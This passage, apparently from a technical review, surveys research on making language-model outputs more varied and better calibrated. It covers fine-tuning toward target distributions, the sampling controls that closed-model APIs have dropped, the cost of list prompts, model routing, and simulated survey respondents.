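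The supervised method lost general ability partly because of its settings. It had no penalty for moving away from the original model, and its learning rate was five times as high. Arabi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune the method to preserve other abilities.

Transfer to new families is also less clear than the average suggests. In another experiment, training on a single distribution removed 33% of the error, while training on five families with the same prompt format removed 24%. Most of the single-distribution model's gain came from two of the five new families, one of them similar in shape to its training distribution, and it did worse than the untrained model on two others. The five-family model improved on all five new families, which is better evidence that it had learned to use the description in the prompt.

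Arabi and colleagues then trained a model on draws of coloured balls from urns and on opinion surveys from different countries. The error fell from 0.26 to 0.03 on new survey questions and from 0.48 to 0.15 on book preferences, a task not used in training. This run lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

They also removed the probabilities from the urn and survey prompts, so the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or the respondent's country. The error still fell from 0.31 to 0.11. Inferring probabilities is a more useful ability than drawing from stated ones, which ordinary code can already do.

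### Supervised training on samples

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on prompts for one number from a stated distribution. They tested whether this training would help with requests such as naming a random city.

One version of the method trained the model on numbers drawn from the target distribution, and the other trained it to match the calculated probability of each token. For example, if 10, 12 and 20 have target probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token, the first digit should be 1 half the time. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with a probability of 0.4 and 2 with a probability of 0.6. Both versions typically cut sampling error to between a quarter and a half of its original level, including on new families of distributions.

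The effect on open-ended requests varied by model. With token probabilities as targets, the share of distinct answers among 100 replies rose from 5.8% to 40.1% for Gemma 3 27B but fell from 36.4% to 18.8% for Llama 3.2 3B. The share doubled to 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, but its NoveltyBench score, which also reflects quality, fell from 3.79 to 2.18. Scores on grade-school maths also fell substantially. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on bare numbers may have taught the models to answer without reasoning.

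*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) used more natural data from over 90 tasks and more than 40 sources, including survey responses, individual people's ratings, poems and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then lists several answers from the same source in random order. The model goes through the data once and trains only on the answers.

The model sees only the description before the first answer. If 70% of first answers are A, it minimizes its average loss by giving A a probability of 70%. On later answers, it learns to adjust to the examples it has already seen, such as one person's earlier ratings. The loss is the same as in ordinary SFT, so the choice of data matters. With equal amounts of data, training on these tasks gave an average of 21.8 different valid answers per 100 attempts, while training on ordinary tests of knowledge and ability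 gave 12.7.

After Spectrum Tuning on the full dataset, Gemma 3 12B gave 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the better of its family's base and instruction-tuned models. The corresponding figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen3 14B, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. On seven new datasets with known distributions, the trained models were closer to the target than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about level in 10 and worse in one. The base models were already much better than the instruction-tuned ones, so improvements over them go beyond restoring what post-training removed.

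Spectrum Tuning also improved calibration. When predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.223 after instruction tuning, 0.015 as a base model and 0.006 after Spectrum Tuning. This test does not measure calibration on factual questions.

Spectrum Tuning's main drawback is that it starts from the base model and replaces the usual chat training. The resulting models have roughly the base model's general abilities and often ignore instructions such as "in five words". Sorensen and colleagues suggest that producing the best chat replies may conflict so much with producing a good spread of answers that developers will need a separate model for each.

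### Models that vary too much

Matching a target sometimes means reducing variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If people split 70/30 over a question, this chance is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. For a model that splits 95/5, it is 0.905. The model's figure divided by the human figure, here 1.56, is above 1 when the model varies too little and below 1 when it varies too much.

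The study compared four instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large surveys. Three models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth, Qwen3.5 2B, started close to 1. On programming problems, where the study compared program structure instead of requiring exact matches, both Gemma models varied too little and both Qwen models too much. Some of the extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs all passed the tests while the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

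Ordinary fine-tuning on the human data moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it. In the surveys, all four models came within 10% of the human level after about 3,000 examples, and the improvement held for respondents whose answers the training hadn't used. Fewer examples could do harm. Early in training, Qwen3.5 2B's ratio on the US General Social Survey rose to 2.22.

A model can match people's amount of variety and still give answers in the wrong proportions. A model that splits 30/70 has the same chance of repeating itself as people who split 70/30, so its ratio would be a perfect 1. A developer also needs to compare the distributions themselves, for example with total variation distance (TV), which would be 0.4 here.

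### Keeping the base model's spread of topics

If human answers aren't available, the base model can supply the target. Springer and colleagues separate the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

P(y|x) = Σ_z R(z|x) · Q(y|x, z)

Here z is a set of topic labels, R is the probability of choosing those labels for prompt x, and Q is the probability of writing response y once the labels are chosen. Ordinary SFT changes both R and Q, while annotation-anchored training aims to change only Q.

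During pretraining, another model adds labels before each passage, such as "TOPIC: family relationships" or "ACTION: departure", and the new model learns to predict both the labels and the text. During SFT, each response also has labels, but the loss excludes them, so the model learns to write a good response on a given topic without learning which topics are more common in the fine-tuning data. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes labels and then a story to fit them. A program can hide the labels.

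The results below show the average entropy of the stories' attributes.

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The headline sixfold reduction in collapse comes from the largest model, where the loss of diversity fell from 1.68 to 0.26. The reduction was about fourfold for the smallest model and twofold for the middle one. The largest model's result is encouraging because the loss of diversity otherwise tends to grow with model size, but at 2.5 billion parameters that model is still small. General abilities changed little. The largest model averaged 62.3% on nine standard tests, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT, and got 36.4% of grade-school maths problems right, compared with 35.4%.

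Repairing an existing model with this method would take a lot of compute, because the method depends on labels added during pretraining. When Springer and colleagues used labels only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model's entropy was 7.06, much closer to ordinary SFT than to the full method. The method therefore requires running a labelling model over the pretraining data, and every reply uses extra tokens for its labels. The experiments stopped at SFT, and later preference tuning could still narrow the choice of topics, especially if it also trained on the labels.

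### Choosing the target

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning implies a target distribution even if the developer doesn't choose one. Equally rewarded responses keep their earlier proportions, so this default target is the distribution from earlier training, adjusted by the reward.

Using the base model as the target is a similar choice. Its spread of topics reflects what people have published, so places and subjects that few people write about will stay rare. That is probably good enough for someone who wants a few different stories, since no particular proportion of stories about sea voyages or murders is correct. A reward such as DARLING's, which favours good answers that differ from one another, also removes the need to choose proportions.

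Proportions matter more when a developer generates thousands of stories for training or testing another model. The witness advantage requires a finite list of outcomes, and Arabi and colleagues leave free-form text to future work. They suggest representing the target with example responses and measuring how similar new text is to them. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) instead set target proportions for one feature of the output. For example, a developer could sort stories by setting and ask for equal numbers in cities, villages and at sea. The developer still has to decide which features matter, and stories with balanced settings could have nearly identical plots.

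Surveys offer a more defensible target for opinions, but someone has to choose the population and the period. The fine-tuning study used General Social Survey answers from 1972 to 2024 without weighting them to represent the population. A developer who wanted current American opinion would need to select recent answers and weight them.

Sorensen and colleagues describe matching a population's opinions as one form of pluralism. Matching makes sense for simulating a survey, where the user names the population and can check the results against real answers. It suits ordinary conversation less well. If people split 70/30 on a policy and a chatbot matched them, about three in ten users would get the minority view with no sign that most people disagree. On factual questions, matching would also reproduce the population's misconceptions. A user who asks about a contested policy is usually better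 served if the model describes the distribution, giving the main views and roughly how many people hold each, instead of sampling one view from it.

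## Closed models, ordinary use and sameness across models

Training toward a target distribution requires access to the model's weights, so people who can use a model only through a company's app or API can't do it. The table below lists what each remedy requires and whether a paying customer of the leading closed models can supply it.

| Remedy | What it needs | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
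| One fitted temperature | Option probabilities, labelled questions | Only if the interface returns probabilities |
| Temperature fitted to a base model (DACA) | Option probabilities, any good base model, unlabelled questions | Only if the interface returns probabilities |
| Higher sampling temperature | A temperature setting | Mostly on older models |
| Stated confidence | A prompt | Yes |
| Stated confidence with a fitted correction | A prompt, labelled questions | Yes |
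| Agreement between samples | About ten calls per question | Yes |
| List of answers, with or without probabilities | A prompt | Yes |
| Random string as a seed | A prompt | Yes |
| Mixing weights or restoring layers | Weights of the base and tuned models | No |
| Rewards for variety | Weights, retraining, a reward model | Only through a suitable fine-tuning service |
| Rewards for honest confidence | Weights, retraining, labelled questions | Only through a suitable fine-tuning service |

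### Settings that providers have removed

Customers had more control over closed models a year or two ago. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no token probabilities, and customers can't turn off its reasoning. The November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra lists no change to these restrictions.

In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Developers also can't turn off the model's reasoning, though the model determines when and how much to reason. Anthropic says that setting any of the three sampling parameters to a non-default value already caused an error on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

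Google (2026) deprecated the same three settings in July. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and Google warns that later generations will return an error. Ignoring a setting is arguably worse than rejecting it, because a developer who raised the temperature to 1.5 would see no error and no extra variety, and might conclude that temperature doesn't affect diversity. Gemini 3 models have also dropped the setting that requested several candidates in one call.

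Some older models give more access to temperature settings and token probabilities. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature setting when its reasoning is off. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users report getting token probabilities from GPT-5.1 but an error from other models in the series. In 2025, Google's *Content generation parameters* described an option that returns log probabilities for up to five of the most likely tokens at each step, but it predates the current models.

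Token probabilities would be less useful on the newest models anyway, because a model that reasons before choosing an option gives that option's letter a very high probability, whether or not it is correct. Luo and colleagues' correction of GPT-4o's confidence relied on a model that answered directly, without reasoning first.

For calibration, a customer's best available option is to ask the model for its confidence in each answer and correct that number using labelled questions. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, a program can replace 90% with 70%. To increase diversity, a customer can do little except change the prompt.

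### What a list costs

To produce one 200-token answer with verbalized sampling, the model writes five candidates and a program keeps one. The user pays for about 1,000 output tokens and discards 800. The table shows the output cost of a million such requests at the standard prices published by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | One answer | Five candidates |
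|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $100 | $500 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $2.50 | $500 | $2,500 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $8,000 | $40,000 |

The extra cost for one person in a chat window is at most about three cents. A company with a million requests a day on Claude Fable 5.2 would pay an extra $32,000 a day, and its users would wait longer for each reply.

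Reasoning makes the relative increase smaller. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before either kind of reply, and the provider bills them as output, the user pays for 1,200 tokens in one case and 2,000 in the other.

A developer can also reduce the waste by asking for five one-line ideas, picking one at random in code and having the model write out only that one. At 20 tokens per idea, this takes about 300 output tokens and a second call. But it varies only the idea, and the model may still develop different ideas in much the same way.

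A user who wants to read all five answers wastes no tokens by asking for them in a list. Five separate calls would also produce 1,000 output tokens, but they would send the prompt five times. With a 3,000-token prompt on Claude Fable 5.2, the list costs 6.4 cents and the separate calls cost 16 cents, although caching the prompt removes most of that difference. The separate calls are also more likely to return the same answer five times. For this user, the list is better, except that some of its entries are lower in quality.

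### People who change no settings

Most people who use a chatbot type a question and read the one reply they get. They don't see token probabilities, and they can use the list prompt only if they know about it. A remedy helps them only if the provider builds it into the model or the app.

Even that may not be enough. MODA, for example, gives varied answers only when the prompt contains a role number, so an app would have to add one. Confidence estimates help only if the app displays them. Otherwise readers judge by the wording and tend to trust plain answers, as Zhou and colleagues found.

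The default behaviour of these models matters because it can carry over into what people write. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 writers produce argumentative essays without help, with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and with suggestions from InstructGPT. Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike across authors and less varied in wording and content, while essays written with GPT-3 showed no such effect. The difference came mainly from InstructGPT's text, and the writers' own sentences were no less varied.

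This comparison links the sameness to post-training more directly than one with unaided writers could, since both groups had help from a language model. It doesn't isolate preference tuning, because InstructGPT had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Both models are also old, and people today are more likely to ask for a whole draft than to accept suggestions as they type.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found a similar effect on ideas in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*. Their study of 36 people compared brainstorming with ChatGPT to brainstorming with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short creative prompts. With ChatGPT, participants had more ideas and described them in more detail, but different people's ideas were closer in meaning.

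An individual user could easily miss this, because it shows only when someone compares several people's work. It also limits how much a list can help. Suppose a model offers everyone the same five ideas. Each user sees plenty of variety, but a thousand users would still share five ideas. If they all choose at random, two users will pick the same idea 20% of the time. If half of them take the first idea and the rest spread evenly over the other four, that rises to 31%. Both are far better than the 100% that a single fixed answer would give. Most tests of list prompts use diversity scores that don't separate variety within a list from variety between lists, and a teacher reading a class's essays would mostly notice variety between lists.

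### Do different companies' models agree?

*Artificial Hivemind* suggests that people who use different chatbots often get similar ideas. Average embedding similarity between different models' responses to the same open-ended prompt ranged from 71% to 82%. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared it to either a river or a weaver.

Some of that similarity arises because the models are answering the same question, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues pointed out, so the percentages overstate how often models share an idea. The shared question explains the metaphors less well. *The One-Word Census* also found that post-training moved a model's answers much closer to those of other companies' models. Developers often train on responses from the same few teacher models or preferences from the same judge models, which would make their models' answers more alike.

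Huang and colleagues found much less agreement among models when they tested travel destinations, and the models also disagreed about restaurants and consumer products. When asked 20 times for destinations for a traveller leaving Indianapolis, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model gave 32 possible destinations in total, the 405-billion-parameter version gave 54, and the 8-billion-parameter version gave 100.

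These results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues counted two models as agreeing only if their five most likely destinations were identical, so a pair that shared four of the five counted as disagreeing. They also asked for probabilities over 300 airports, where small differences add up. A metaphor needs only one familiar image, so models can easily share a favourite metaphor and still disagree about airports.

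A remedy that makes one model's answers more varied might not make them less similar to other models' answers. If two companies got their models to offer five metaphors for time, the two lists might be nearly the same. Testing for this would require pooling several models' answers before and after the remedy, but most experiments on remedies compare a model only with itself.

### Sending each prompt to a different model

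If models do differ, a service can use several of them. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers to each prompt from 18 open models in four families. They scored each set on diversity coverage, the quality-weighted measure of distinct answers they also used in their prompt comparison. On 1,000 open-ended prompts from real conversations, the best single model averaged 23.8%. Choosing the best model for each prompt with hindsight would have given 33.0%. They also found that no model was consistently best among recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

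Their router has to choose a model before any has answered, so they trained small neural networks on 700 of the prompts to predict which model would do best. On held-out prompts, the router reached 26.3%, about a quarter of the possible gain.

| Method | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 42.6 | 3.0 | 23.8% |
| Random model for each prompt | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |
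| Router | 38.1 | 3.6 | 26.3% |
| Best model for each prompt, with hindsight | 38.8 | 4.5 | 33.0% |

The router's advantage came from better answers. It gave fewer distinct answers than the best single model, so "wider coverage" is a slightly misleading description of the result. Taking half the answers from each of the two best models reached only 23.8%, no better than using one.

The results were weaker on 92 hand-picked prompts that the router hadn't trained on. The best version of the router scored 40.7%, compared with 38.6% for the model that had done best on the training prompts. But the best single model for the new prompts, chosen with hindsight, scored 47.0%. A developer with a narrow use might therefore gain more from testing a few models on typical prompts than from training a router.

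The 26.3% version also uses each candidate model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires access to all the models' weights. A version that uses one separate text encoder instead reached 25.7% and could work with closed models. The training set for either version required about 630,000 scored answers (50 from each of 18 models for each of 700 prompts).

A router does little to make different users' answers less alike, because it always sends the same prompt to the same model. A service could instead assign models to users at random, but this would help only where the models' most common answers differ. Each user would also get a less complete set of answers, by Liu and colleagues' measure.

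### Simulated people who match only on average

In simulated surveys, a developer can correct the share of people who give each answer and still get the wrong combinations of answers. Suppose half of a country's population is religious, and exactly those people vote conservative. A program that draws each answer independently matches both totals. But a quarter of its simulated people are religious and don't vote conservative, and another quarter vote conservative and aren't religious, though nobody in that country fits either description.

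Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this with 100 questions from each of two surveys of US residents, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Six language models answered as people with given attributes, such as a woman in her thirties. For each real respondent, the researchers measured the distance to the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which reflects the people the simulation covers badly, and divided it by the same figure calculated among the real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people are as close as another human sample would be, and a higher ratio is worse.

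| Source of the simulated people | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Same models, after matching the answers to each question | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Separate draws from the real answers to each question | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Draws that also copy the correlations between questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |

All six models did worse than drawing each answer separately, which ignores any connection between one answer and the next. Matching the models' answers to the real distribution on every question removed roughly a third to a half of the excess over 1. A check of the answer distributions alone would then have shown no error, even though roughly half to two-thirds of the excess remained.

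The models also failed in different ways. On the World Values Survey, Llama 3.3 70B's simulated people were unusually close to some real respondents, while other respondents had no close match. This looks like mode collapse at the level of whole people. On the election survey, some of GPT-5.4 nano's simulated people were unlike any real respondent.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in two ways. The statistical methods used the real answers, which nobody has before running a survey, and the models were given at most three of a simulated person's earlier answers when answering the next question. Giving them all the earlier answers, allowing more reasoning or using larger models brought some results close to, or slightly below, those of separate draws. No setting that Kumagae and Kaneko tried matched the method that copies correlations.

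This limits the remedy that worked best in Jang and colleagues' survey test, asking the model for the population's distribution and drawing from it in code. Even if the model gave the exact distribution of answers to every question, drawing the answers one question at a time would give the 1.16 and 1.25 in the table. That is good enough for estimating how many people support a policy, but not for finding out which other views those supporters hold or for testing a product on simulated customers who each have to make sense as a person.
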